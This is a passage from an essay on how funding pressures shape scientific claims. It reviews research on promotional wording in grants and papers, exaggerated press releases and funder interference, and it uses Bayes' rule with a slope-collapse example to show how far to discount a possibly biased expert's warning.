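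The promotional words may not cause even this small difference. Applicants with a strong idea have more reason to call it groundbreaking, and Peng and colleagues found that promotional proposals cited more unusual combinations of earlier research, their measure of novelty. Novelty on this measure didn't predict funding, so it can't fully explain the difference. But a good grants office might improve both the wording and the research plan. The team also automatically replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms, and a language model then rated most of the proposals as less positive, but no reviewer read the altered versions. A convincing test would give reviewers the same proposal with and without the promotional words.

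Some readers seem to dislike promotional language. In *Unintended Negative Impacts of Promotional Language in Patent Evaluation*, Zhao, Zhang and Peng (2026) applied nearly the same word list to 2.7 million American patent applications. Applications in the fifth with the fewest promotional words won patents 5.5 percentage points more often than similar applications in the fifth with the most, even though promotional applications scored slightly higher on novelty. Patent examiners compare each claim with earlier inventions, while grant reviewers judge work not yet done. If this difference explains the contrasting results, exaggeration should help most where readers have the least to check it against, as with many warnings about rare hazards.

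### From the proposal to the paper

Exaggerated grant proposals would matter less to the public if the resulting papers were restrained. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Strategic decoupling between grant and publication language in AI and cancer research*, matched 400 funded grant abstracts from the United States and China with papers from the same projects. Google's Gemini model scored each text from 1 to 10 for grand claims about things like national priorities and benefits to society. Two people also scored a fifth of the pairs, and their scores mostly agreed with Gemini's. In both countries, grant abstracts for artificial intelligence contained many more of these claims than those for cancer immunology. In both fields, the papers scored much lower than the grant abstracts.

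Wang and Sun conclude that scientists adopt the language funders want while protecting the research itself. The drop in grand language from proposals to papers fits that conclusion, but they scored only the wording, not whether the research was sound. They also chose the most-cited paper from each grant, which left out weaker papers that might have kept more of the hype. Some drop is to be expected anyway, because scientists write proposals to justify funding and papers to report findings.

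Papers have nevertheless become more promotional over the decades. In a 2023 study, Millar and colleagues searched 2.39 million abstracts of papers from NIH-funded research and found that 133 of the 139 promotional words had become more common since 1985. The combined frequency of those 133 words rose by 5,335 uses per million words, compared with 7,690 for the words that rose in the grant abstracts. This is compatible with Wang and Sun's result because a paper can be plainer than its own proposal and still be more promotional than a paper from 1985. Millar and colleagues suggest that scientists reuse phrases from their applications. That is plausible, but the parallel rise is weak evidence for it, since any two things that rise steadily for 35 years will correlate.

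Authors may also have their own reasons to keep promotional words. *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 136,615 abstracts from Nature, Science and PNAS. Each additional percentage point of promotional words, or about two words per abstract, was associated with 9 to 14 per cent more citations a year and 5 to 11 per cent more mentions online. The lower figures come from calculations that adjusted for journal, year, broad field, number of authors and other factors, but could not adjust for how important each discovery was. For example, "first" counted as a promotional word, and scientists who really are the first to find something will probably use it and get cited.

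Reviewers' reactions to promotional writing seem to depend on how novel the paper is. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared the introductions of 15,328 Nature Communications papers with the reviewers' comments. Stronger promotion was associated with more favourable reviews for highly novel papers, and with more disagreement among reviewers for moderately novel ones. The journal had published all of these papers, so the data exclude any that were rejected because their promotion put reviewers off.

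### Exaggeration in university press releases

Most people hear about new research from the news, and journalists often work from a press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 health-related press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories. A release counted as exaggerated if it gave more direct advice than the article, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or applied a finding from animals or cells to people when the article had not. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work on releases from 2014 and 2015.

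| Type of exaggeration | Releases in 2011 | Releases in 2014–15 | News in 2011, if the release exaggerated | News in 2011, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 51% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 27% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals or cells to people | 36% | 21% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in science news was already in university press releases, though journalists usually get the blame. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* extended the comparison to 534 releases from journals, with broadly similar results. Exaggeration in the releases was again linked to exaggeration in the news for claims about causes and animal research. The link disappeared for advice, where exaggeration is hard to define. For example, a press officer who added a warning not to eat too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating if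 the journal article had not given the same warning.

Exaggeration brought the universities little obvious benefit. In 2011, 57 per cent of releases that exaggerated causal claims got into the news, compared with 50 per cent of those that didn't, a gap that could be due to chance. The later British sample showed no clear advantage either. But a Dutch team, whose work Bratton and colleagues describe, found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

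Some of the exaggeration probably had nothing to do with money. Bratton and colleagues suggest that universities described animal experiments as if they were about people partly to avoid revealing that they had animal laboratories. Most of the universities later signed an agreement to be more open, which may be why this type of exaggeration became less common.

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether caution reduces news coverage, with nine British press offices and 312 releases. For some releases, the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" the risk of cancer when a study had found only a correlation. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of the stories from these releases, compared with 52 per cent for the other releases. In both groups, 55 per cent of releases got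 coverage. The trial had little ability to detect differences, because press offices rejected some of the suggestions and had often worded the other releases carefully anyway.

Press offices can apparently change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found overstated causal claims in 28 per cent of releases from early 2014 and 13 per cent from early 2015, just after the work by Sumner and colleagues had attracted wide attention. Part of the fall may have been due to chance, since a similar count for 2011 found 19 per cent.

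They also found that about 40 per cent of the journal articles based on correlations had already drawn causal conclusions. A reader who checks a press release against the article won't catch an overstatement that the scientists made in both. None of these teams compared scientists who urgently needed a grant with those who did not, so nobody knows how much of the exaggeration comes from competition for funding.

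### Public funders that want scientists to say less

Some public funders try to stop scientists from reporting unwelcome results. McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, surveyed researchers from 208 published trials of programmes to improve diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking or drug use. Of the 98 who answered the relevant questions, 18 reported that a funder had tried to suppress, delay or alter the findings, or interfered in a similar way. The most common complaint, from nine researchers, was that a funder was reluctant to publish results it considered unfavourable.

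Nine of the 18 had money from government bodies whose main job was not research, such as health departments, and five from dedicated research agencies. None had money only from industry or philanthropy. The numbers are too small to rank the funders, but government bodies do have an interest in the results. A health department that has paid for an anti-smoking programme would like to hear that it worked, just as a company testing its own drug would.

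The figure of about one in five is uncertain. Only half of the authors responded, so the true share among the 208 could be from 9 per cent, if none of the non-respondents had experienced interference, to 59 per cent, if all of them had. The survey also missed any trial that a funder had suppressed completely. But the figure may overstate the problem, because the researchers counted authors who had experienced something only "a little" and had no account from the funders.

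Scientists who work for a government seem to face more suppression than those in universities. McCrabb and colleagues cite a survey of Australian ecologists and conservation scientists in which 34 per cent of government respondents reported suppression, compared with 5 per cent in universities. In a 2015 survey of Canadian federal scientists, 24 per cent said that somebody had asked them to leave findings out of a report. These surveys cover fields closer to hazard research, and they fit what happened at Mammoth Lakes, where the scientists' employer had the power to change the warning system.

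### Economists and the flagged words

In early 2025 American federal agencies began screening research grants for words such as "diversity", "women" and "climate crisis", and journalists published lists of the flagged words. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) treated this as a natural experiment, meaning an outside change that affects some people more than others. They collected 28,081 economics papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists often post papers before journals review them, so a change in what they write shows up quickly.

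They divided American universities by how much of their research money came from the federal government, and classified each paper by where most of its authors worked. They then compared the change in wording between the two groups:

effect = (after − before, at more dependent universities) − (after − before, at less dependent universities).

Comparing the more dependent universities with the others cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in a topic. The share of papers that used flagged words in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points at the more dependent universities relative to the others. The drop is substantial, because only about 11 per cent of all the papers used the words this way.

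The drop is also close to the limit of what the data can detect, with a p-value of 0.052 in one version of the calculation and 0.025 in another. When the researchers followed individual authors and classified them by their own university, the drop shrank to 1.2 points and could have been due to chance.

The effect persisted after Rohner and colleagues excluded papers that acknowledged federal funding, and economics receives little federal money. They think self-censorship is a better explanation than cancelled grants. Economists may also have been responding to what they thought their university administrators wanted.

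It is less clear whether economists changed their subjects or only their vocabulary. About half of the estimated drop came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists changed subjects. But that part of the estimate was not statistically significant on its own. For the environment, the use of flagged words fell while a separate count of papers on the topic hardly changed. An economist could have kept studying the damage from climate change but stopped writing "climate crisis".

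The experiment is better evidence of causation than the studies of grant proposals, because the pressure came from outside and began at a known time. The pressure was to say less about subjects the government disliked. A government that wanted more alarm might be able to push the other way, as Wojick and Michaels feared, but the experiment didn't test that. It also didn't test whether the economists' results changed.

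### How to test whether grants inflate hazards

The studies of proposals and papers give good evidence that scientists use more promotional wording than they used to, and weaker evidence that the wording helps them win grants. The economics study shows that a threat to funding can also change researchers' vocabulary and perhaps their choice of topic. A seismologist who needs a grant may calculate a higher probability of an earthquake than one who doesn't, but these studies don't establish that, and counting adjectives can't detect it.

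A study that varied how much scientists need their next grant would better test how competition affects their claims than one comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost. Luck accounts for much of the difference between narrow winners and losers, but the winners will soon want another grant, and the losers may want one even more.

Suppose a government funds flood research and decides by lottery which teams get ten years of guaranteed money and which get three years and must then compete for more. Each team receives the same river records and estimates the chance of a flood above a certain height within 30 years. Some of the records are simulations for which the organisers know the right answer, but the teams can't tell which. The panel that decides on renewals sees the estimates, as it normally would, and the organisers publish all of them. If the teams on short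 grants gave higher probabilities, the need for renewal would be the likely cause. That difference alone wouldn't show which group was more accurate, so the organisers would check both groups' estimates for the simulated records against the known answers.

The main difficulty is finding enough teams. Suppose that estimates from equally secure teams typically vary by a factor of two, and that the need for renewal multiplies a team's estimate by k. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, the number of teams needed in each group is roughly

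n = 16 × (ln 2)² / (ln k)².

If insecure teams doubled their estimates, 16 teams in each group would be enough. If they raised them by 25 per cent, the study would need about 150 in each group, which is more than many hazard fields could supply. Giving each team several rivers to analyse would reduce the number somewhat.

A cheaper study could follow scientists who move from short contracts to permanent posts and check whether their estimates of the same hazard fall relative to those of colleagues still on short contracts. This study would be less reliable because the scientists who get permanent posts may have been more cautious from the start.

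## Calculating how far to discount a claim

Nobody has measured how much the need for a grant changes a scientist's estimate of a hazard, but people still have to decide how far to believe a warning. They can use Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, to calculate how much a warning from an expert who may be biased should change their belief. The calculation uses three numbers: how probable the claim seemed before the expert spoke, how often the expert would warn if the hazard were serious, and how often the expert would warn if it were not.

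### How bias weakens a warning

Suppose a town council worries that the slope above the town might collapse. About one in ten slopes of this kind is dangerous, so the council's prior probability of danger is 10 per cent. A neutral geologist would warn the council 90 per cent of the time if the slope were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were safe.

If this geologist inspected 1,000 such slopes, 100 dangerous and 900 safe, the geologist would warn about 90 of the dangerous ones and 90 of the safe ones. Half of the 180 warnings would be correct, so a council that hears a warning should raise its estimate of the probability that the slope is dangerous from 10 to 50 per cent (the posterior probability).

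The calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then becomes

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a warning if the slope is dangerous, divided by the probability of a warning if it is safe. For the neutral geologist it is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1, or a probability of 50 per cent. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses this ratio to measure how informative a piece of evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the evidence should not change the odds.

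Now suppose the geologist wants a grant to monitor the slope, and this raises the chance of a warning about a safe slope from 10 to 40 per cent. Across the 1,000 slopes, the geologist would give 90 correct warnings and 360 false ones. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and a warning raises the council's belief that a slope is unsafe to only 20 per cent.

If the geologist would warn whatever the slope looked like, the ratio is 1 and the council's belief stays at 10 per cent. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) proves a more general version. If speakers always want the same response and can say anything without penalty, they will all send whichever message works best, and listeners who understand this will ignore it.

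A biased warning can therefore be worthless, but it is not evidence that the slope is safe. People seem to treat unreliable claims as evidence of the opposite. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) reports that people's belief in a claim fell slightly when they were told that an unreliable person had made it. Belief should fall only if the source makes the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. A geologist like that would warn about safe slopes more often than dangerous ones, and wanting a grant gives nobody a reason to do that.

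### Reassurance from the same geologist

Even an alarmist's reassurance doesn't prove that a slope is safe. Assume that a geologist who doesn't warn the council tells it that the slope is safe. The neutral geologist reassures the council about 10 of the 100 dangerous slopes and 810 of the 900 safe ones. After hearing that reassurance, the council should put the chance of danger at 10 in 820, or 1.2 per cent.

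The grant-seeker who warns about 40 per cent of safe slopes also misses 10 dangerous ones, but reassures the council about only 540 safe ones. A slope this geologist calls safe therefore has a 10 in 550, or 1.8 per cent, chance of being dangerous, so the reassurance is slightly weaker than the neutral geologist's. The extra false warnings have reduced the number of correct reassurances but not the number of mistaken ones.

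Reassurance from a grant-seeker is stronger evidence only if the bias also makes the geologist less likely to miss a real danger. This could happen if the geologist examined every crack and reported a danger at the slightest sign of one. If the chance of missing a dangerous slope fell from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, a slope the geologist called safe would have a 1 in 541 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.2 per cent.

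| Geologist | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Belief after a warning | Belief after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Seeks a grant, gives more false warnings | 90% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Seeks a grant, also misses fewer dangers | 99% | 40% | 22% | 0.2% |
| Warns whatever the facts | 100% | 100% | 10% | never reassures |

With false warnings at 40 per cent, the grant-seeker's reassurance is worth more than the neutral geologist's only if the grant-seeker misses fewer than about 6.7 per cent of dangerous slopes. Whether the miss rate falls that low depends on how the bias works. A geologist who inspects slopes normally and then exaggerates in the report still misses nearly as many dangerous slopes.

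Little describes a check on such reasoning. The average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the prior. The grant-seeker in the second row warns about 45 per cent of slopes. The posterior is 20 per cent after a warning and 1.8 per cent without one, and 0.45 × 20 plus 0.55 × 1.8 comes to about 10, the prior. Anyone who becomes more afraid when a scientist warns must therefore become a little less afraid when the scientist doesn't. A critic who considers a scientist's warnings almost worthless can treat that scientist's reassurance as decisive only if it is very rare.

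The astronomers who reassured the public about asteroid 2024 YR4 worked in a field that needed money, so they stood to gain from public worry. They also had good reason to keep tracking an object that might hit Earth. Both facts are reasons to believe them, but the second is stronger because it makes a missed danger less likely.

### Statements against interest

A person makes a statement against interest when they report something that loses them money, standing or support. Suppose a developer wants to build houses below the slope and hires a geologist, who then warns the council. Many people would find that warning more convincing than one from a neutral geologist.

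They would be right if the developer's money had discouraged false warnings more than true ones. For example, the geologist might warn about 50 per cent of dangerous slopes, where the evidence is too clear to ignore, but only 1 per cent of safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then 50, and a warning raises the council's belief from 10 to 85 per cent. But if the developer blocks half of all warnings, whether true or false, the rates are 45 and 5 per cent. The ratio is still 9, so the warnings that get through are no more convincing than a neutral geologist's.

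Economists study this as costly signalling. In Little's version, being believed is worth 1 to the speaker, and the cost of sending the message depends on whether the claim is true. Listeners can use the message to tell true claims from false ones if sending it costs less than 1 when the claim is true and more than 1 when it is false, so the cost must differ between the two cases.

The scientists at Mammoth Lakes faced threats and hostile signs whether or not magma was rising under the valley. Their willingness to put up with this suggests that they believed their warning, but sincere people can be wrong. They also risked ridicule if nothing erupted. That risk was a better reason for others to believe them, because it gave them a reason to keep quiet unless they had good evidence.

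People also easily misjudge what is against someone's interest. A geologist who contradicts a developer loses one client but may gain work from the residents who oppose the houses.

### When a speaker's motive is relevant

A speaker's motive must sometimes be relevant to how far to discount her claim, because the likelihood ratio depends on how she would behave. "She says the slope is dangerous because she wants a grant" can therefore be relevant, even though it looks like an *ad hominem* argument. Logic textbooks list that kind of argument, an attack on the speaker instead of the claim, as a fallacy.

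A scientist's interest in funding is relevant when listeners have to take her word for something. The blog post *Argument Screens Off Authority* contrasts a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising statement about rocks without explaining it. A listener can reasonably give the geologist's statement a probability of 90 per cent and the delinquent's 10 per cent, because the speaker's identity is the only evidence available. If two people instead explain their reasoning in detail and give references, the listener can judge the explanations. The better a listener can check an argument, the less the speaker's identity adds.

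Hahn and colleagues likewise accept that an argument may sometimes have to "stand on its own", but say that listeners should treat medical advice from a doctor differently from the same advice on an anonymous blog. They show how to include doubts about a source in Bayes' rule. Suppose the council thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the geologist is neutral and a one-third chance that she would warn whatever the facts. The probability that she warns about a safe slope is

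2/3 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.40,

which is one way to arrive at the 40 per cent in the example. The probability that she warns about a dangerous slope is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.93. A warning then raises the council's belief to 21 per cent.

Even if neutral geologists never made a mistake, those probabilities would be 1/3 and 1, so the likelihood ratio would be 3 and the council's belief would rise only to 25 per cent. The geologist's word alone can't raise it further, however strong she says her evidence is. Hahn and colleagues found the same ceiling for any partly reliable source. To raise the council's belief above 25 per cent, she has to show it something that doesn't depend on her honesty.

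She might show the council the results of drilling. Suppose a survey with many boreholes finds a weak layer of clay in 80 per cent of dangerous slopes, a survey with one borehole finds it in 10 per cent, and neither finds it in a safe slope. If the larger survey finds nothing, the council's estimate of the chance that the slope is dangerous should fall from 10 per cent to 2.2 per cent. If the single borehole finds nothing, the estimate should fall only to 9.1 per cent. Neither calculation depends on who paid for the drilling.

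We can use the same reasoning to tell good arguments for safety from bad ones. Hahn and colleagues compare "ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the claim that a drug is safe because 50 published studies found no side effects. Both rely on a lack of contrary evidence, but the drug argument is stronger because the studies probably would have found any common side effects.

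Funding becomes relevant again if the council has to trust the driller to report every borehole or record the depths correctly. Most technical claims combine parts that outsiders can check with parts they can't. Anyone with the formula can repeat the Nankai Trough calculation, but few people can inspect the records of the harbour at Murotsu. Knowing who paid helps readers decide which parts to check, but it is a reason to doubt only the parts that nobody has checked.

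Some theorists of argument take the stricter view that personal attacks break the rules of discussion and should not affect belief. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem and a Bayesian congruent prior model* (Bhatia and Oaksford, 2015) tested this and concluded that people respond to whether the attack is relevant, and probably couldn't stop doing so even in a courtroom. A court may still have good reason to exclude such evidence, because jurors can give it too much weight. But a council trying to find out whether a slope is dangerous shouldn't ignore relevant information.

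A surprising warning should also lower trust in the person who gives it. Before the warning, the council gave the geologist a two-thirds chance of being neutral. Afterwards it should lower that chance to 26 per cent, because someone who always warns was much more likely to give a warning than someone neutral. A council that already thought the danger 90 per cent likely would lower it only to 62 per cent. Two groups can therefore hear the same warning and reasonably form very different opinions of the scientist. But it would be a mistake for the council to use its lower opinion to discount the same warning again, since its 21 per cent estimate of the danger already allows for the chance that the geologist always warns.

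### Biased talk that costs nothing

So far the geologist's bias has been fixed, but scientists and their listeners can react to each other. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied an informed speaker whose goals differ somewhat from the listener's, and who can say anything without penalty or being checked. They found that the speaker can credibly indicate only a broad category, not exact information, and that the categories can generally be finer when the two people's goals are closer.

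Suppose, for example, that the danger of a slope is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that the council wants to spend exactly that amount on protection. The geologist wants it to spend 10 more. If the council believed exact figures, a geologist who measured 52 would say 62. The council would learn to subtract 10, the geologist would learn to add 20, and so on, until the council could no longer work out the danger from the figures.

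The words "low" and "high" can survive. Let x be the boundary between them. The council responds to each word with the middle of its range, which is x/2 for "low" and (100 + x)/2 for "high". At the boundary the geologist must have no preference between the two words, so the spending she wants, x + 10, must be halfway between the responses:

x + 10 = (x + 50) / 2, which gives x = 30.

"Low" therefore means 0 to 30, and "high" means 30 to 100. If she wanted only 5 more than the council did, she could use three categories, with boundaries near 13 and 47. If she wanted at least 25 more, no word would carry any information. In each case, her vaguest word covers the most serious hazards, where the council most needs detail.

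The council allows for the exaggeration, so on average it is not misled. But it spends 65 both on a slope that needs 35 and on one that needs 95, and the geologist can't correct these errors. Both she and the council would be better off if she could prove that she was telling the truth.

Shared goals also limit lying. In another of Little's models, a speaker cares partly about getting a favourable response and partly about the listener making the right decision. Honesty is possible as long as the speaker cares about the response no more than about the decision. This may be why a company's private estimates are sometimes more useful than its public ones. DuPont, for example, was advising itself when it set an internal limit for the chemical it used.

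Concern for reputation does less to keep experts honest than one might expect. Little notes that experts who want to appear competent may tell the truth, but they may also repeat what their audience already believes or overstate their evidence. An expert who has found nothing useful is reluctant to admit it, and secure funding would not remove that reluctance.

### What missing evidence reveals

Speakers who can't lie can still choose what to disclose. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyses a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. If disclosure is free and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer should assume that the missing information is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything.

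A version of the argument in Little's survey also applies to the slope. Suppose the developer has a site survey that scores the slope's safety from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. If developers published only scores above 50, the council would assume that an unpublished score averaged 25. A developer with a score of 40 would then prefer to publish it. Once everyone above 25 published, the council would assume an average of 12.5 for unpublished scores, and developers just below 25 would have to publish too. This continues until only the worst possible score is worth hiding.

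The argument fails if the council doesn't know whether a survey exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. If the seller stays silent about a bad product, buyers can't tell whether the seller is hiding a result or has none. If half of all developers had never commissioned a survey, silence would imply an average score of about 41, and developers with lower scores would hide them. If only one in ten had no survey, silence would imply a score of about 24, and developers would gain less by hiding low scores. Public registers of planned studies reduce this uncertainty.

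Even a register may not include everything. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, modelled a company that publicly commits to one study but can privately run others and publish only the results it likes. They cite a count of 4,209 trials that had to report results to American regulators in 2018 and 2019. Only 40.9 per cent did so within the required year.

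Their main example can be restated in terms of a drug. Doctors don't prescribe it if they think the chance that it works is below one-third, prescribe it to some patients if the chance is between one-third and two-thirds, and prescribe it widely above that. If a public trial leads doctors to put the chance at one-half, the company could gain by doing another study and publishing it only if it succeeds. Doctors who suspect this will trust the company less. If the public trial leads them to put the chance at three-quarters, the company has nothing to gain from a secret study, so they have less reason to suspect one. Doctors also don't need to be suspicious if they know how many extra studies the company could have done, since the company can show them every one.

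Readers should apply the same suspicion to a scientist who seeks a grant. A laboratory that examined a dozen organs and reported damage in one should tell readers about the other eleven. If it doesn't, and readers know it examined them, they can reasonably assume those organs were healthy. However, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that many people in laboratory games were not suspicious enough of missing information.

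A favourable message can also count against a claim if it leaves out the stronger evidence a reader would expect. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a reference for a university applicant that says only that James is punctual and polite. If the developer's geologist spent a year on the slope and reports only that the grass looks healthy, the council may sensibly become more worried. A geologist with the means to find stronger evidence of safety, and a reason to reassure the council, would have reported that evidence if it existed. This differs from the mistake of treating a biased warning as evidence of safety.

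Knowing an adviser's motives does not always leave listeners better informed. Onuchic (2022), in *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, modelled a seller who earns more from some objects than others and reveals information to steer buyers towards the profitable ones. When buyers can see what the seller earns on each object, steering no longer works, and the seller may stop revealing information. A rule that makes experts declare their interests therefore works better alongside a duty to publish their data.

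*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with uncheckable talk at one end and evidence that nobody can fake at the other. Most warnings fall somewhere in between. Scientists who publish their measurements and methods move a claim closer to such evidence, so readers have less need to guess at motives.

### How much the guesses matter

The council would mostly have to guess the numbers used in all these calculations. The false-warning rate of 40 per cent, for example, was an assumption. But the council can check how much the answer changes when the assumptions change. This table keeps the chance of a warning about a dangerous slope at 90 per cent and varies the other two inputs.

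| Chance of a warning if the slope is safe | Belief after a warning, prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 50% | 79% |
| 20% | 4% | 33% | 66% |
| 40% | 2% | 20% | 49% |
| 60% | 1.5% | 14% | 39% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% | 30% |

With a prior of 10 per cent, a council that was unsure whether the false-warning rate was 20 or 60 per cent could arrive at a probability anywhere from 14 to 33 per cent after the warning. That range is wide, but it excludes both of the positions people usually take in arguments about grant-seekers, that the warning settles the matter and that it means nothing. The prior matters at least as much as the bias. A council that began at 30 per cent and strongly distrusted the geologist would be more worried after the warning than one that began at 1 per cent and trusted her completely.

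Measured funding effects can narrow the guess, but only with further assumptions. If independent studies favoured a product 50 times in 100, the Cochrane ratio of 1.27 implies that sponsored studies would do so about 64 times. If half of 100 products work and independent studies are right 90 per cent of the time, independent studies would favour 45 of the 50 products that work and 5 of the 50 that don't. If all 14 extra favourable results from sponsored studies concerned products that don't work, sponsored studies would favour 19 of those 50, or 38 per cent.

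The 40 per cent in the example is therefore about right if seeking a grant distorts warnings as much as sponsorship distorts drug trials, on a pessimistic reading of the trial figures. Some of the extra favourable results in sponsored trials probably came from drugs that do work, because companies tend to test better drugs. Grant agencies also usually have less to gain from a particular answer, so 40 per cent looks severe for an ordinary grant.

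Severe bias does occur. Passive smoking is harmful, but 94 per cent of reviews by authors with tobacco ties reassured readers about it, compared with 13 per cent of other reviews. A reader might have started with a 10 per cent belief that passive smoking was harmful. Even if authors with tobacco ties would also have reassured readers about every harmless exposure, one of their reassuring reviews could have lowered that belief only to 9.4 per cent. If the other authors would have reassured readers about 90 per cent of harmless exposures, one of their reassuring reviews would have lowered it to 1.6 per cent.

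The council can also reverse the calculation and ask how biased the geologist would have to be to change its decision. Suppose that protecting the town costs one-eighth as much as the damage it would prevent. Protection is then worth buying if the probability of danger is above 12.5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 7. With a prior of 10 per cent, the false-warning rate f at which the council should stop caring about the warning satisfies

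1/9 × 0.9/f = 1/7, which gives f = 0.70.

The council should protect the town whether the geologist would warn about 20, 40 or 60 per cent of safe slopes, so it doesn't need to know the true rate. It needs to argue about her motives only if someone has grounds to think she would warn about more than 70 per cent of them. A council that initially put the probability of collapse at 1 per cent would not act even on a neutral geologist's warning, which would raise its estimate only to 8 per cent. That council would do better to find out how often such slopes collapse than to investigate the geologist's grants.

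## How people react when told who paid

People who learn who paid for a study rarely calculate a discount with Bayes' rule, as the town council did. When they read that a scientist has consulted for a manufacturer, they have to guess how much that matters. Don Moore, who studies such judgments, says in Relias Media's *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* that people find this very difficult. A patient may suspect that a company's payments have influenced a doctor, but can't tell by how much. People reacted strongly to such disclosures in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

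### An alleged conflict can do as much damage as bad evidence

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. They gave 439 American students a list of unfamiliar scientific claims, some of them invented. In one, a Dr Martinez claimed that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone. Others came with an extra sentence, for example that Martinez's study had no control group, or that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". The team then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States.

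| What the extra sentence alleged | Fall in support, students | Fall in support, adults |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the study | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Faked data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| A financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| A degree from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| A reputation for sloppy work | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The differences among the first four rows could be due to chance, as could the small drops in the last two. A conflict of interest therefore did about as much damage as proof that the scientist had faked the data.

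That can't be the right way to weigh evidence. Faked data support nothing and a study without a control group supports very little, but a consultant's study may be sound. The equal falls don't show which reaction was wrong, though. People may have made too much of the consultancy, too little of the missing control group, or both. They also had only the scientist's word for each claim, which is when a speaker's motives matter most. Ignoring the reputation for sloppy work is harder to defend, since careless research is unreliable whoever pays for it.

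Barnes told Dolan (2018), in *Study suggests attacking the motives of scientists is just as damaging*, that a single paper settles nothing and that he wanted to see the result repeated with different materials. His second experiment had used the same claims and wording as the first. If the effect is real, it helps anyone who wants to discredit a scientist, because a conflict of interest is fairly easy to allege, as Fradera (2018) points out in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques*. Barnes and colleagues cite a finding that 91 per cent of anti-vaccine websites claim that medicine is full of conflicts of interest.

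### Doctors and reviewers who knew the funder

Doctors can judge a trial's methods better than most people, so they have less need to rely on the funder's name. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether they rely on it anyway. According to NEJM Clinician, 269 American specialists in internal medicine each read summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of the methods and the funding statement, which named no funder, the NIH, or a drug company with financial ties to the lead author.

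The doctors recognised which trials had better methods and trusted them more. But at every level of quality, they had less confidence in company-funded trials, and they were half as willing to prescribe a drug after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. This worried Kesselheim's team, who wrote that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure, should be a primary determinant of its credibility" (quoted in Petrie-Flom Center, 2012).

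Others defended the doctors, and one defense, *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), appeared on NEJM's own blog. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* gives the best reason. Readers can't tell from a summary whether a sponsor withheld data, left other trials unpublished or hired a ghostwriter, so if sponsors do these things more often than other funders, it is rational to have less confidence in their trials, even ones that look rigorous. The Cochrane review supports this reasoning, because it found an industry bias that the standard quality checks did not explain.

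It is less clear whether the doctors discounted the company-funded trials too much. On the pessimistic reading of the Cochrane figures, and assuming half of all drugs work, a doctor should be 90 per cent confident that a drug works after a favourable independent trial and 70 per cent confident after a favourable company-funded one. That difference could halve the number of doctors willing to prescribe the drug, if many of them want to be about 80 per cent sure. The company-funded trials also had a lead author with financial ties, so the experiment can't separate distrust of the funder from distrust of the author.

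Later experiments with doctors did not find the same thing. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised study of Dutch psychiatrists, found that a funding statement did not change how reliable they considered a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Psychiatrists who saw drug company representatives or took company money found the trial more credible. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners.

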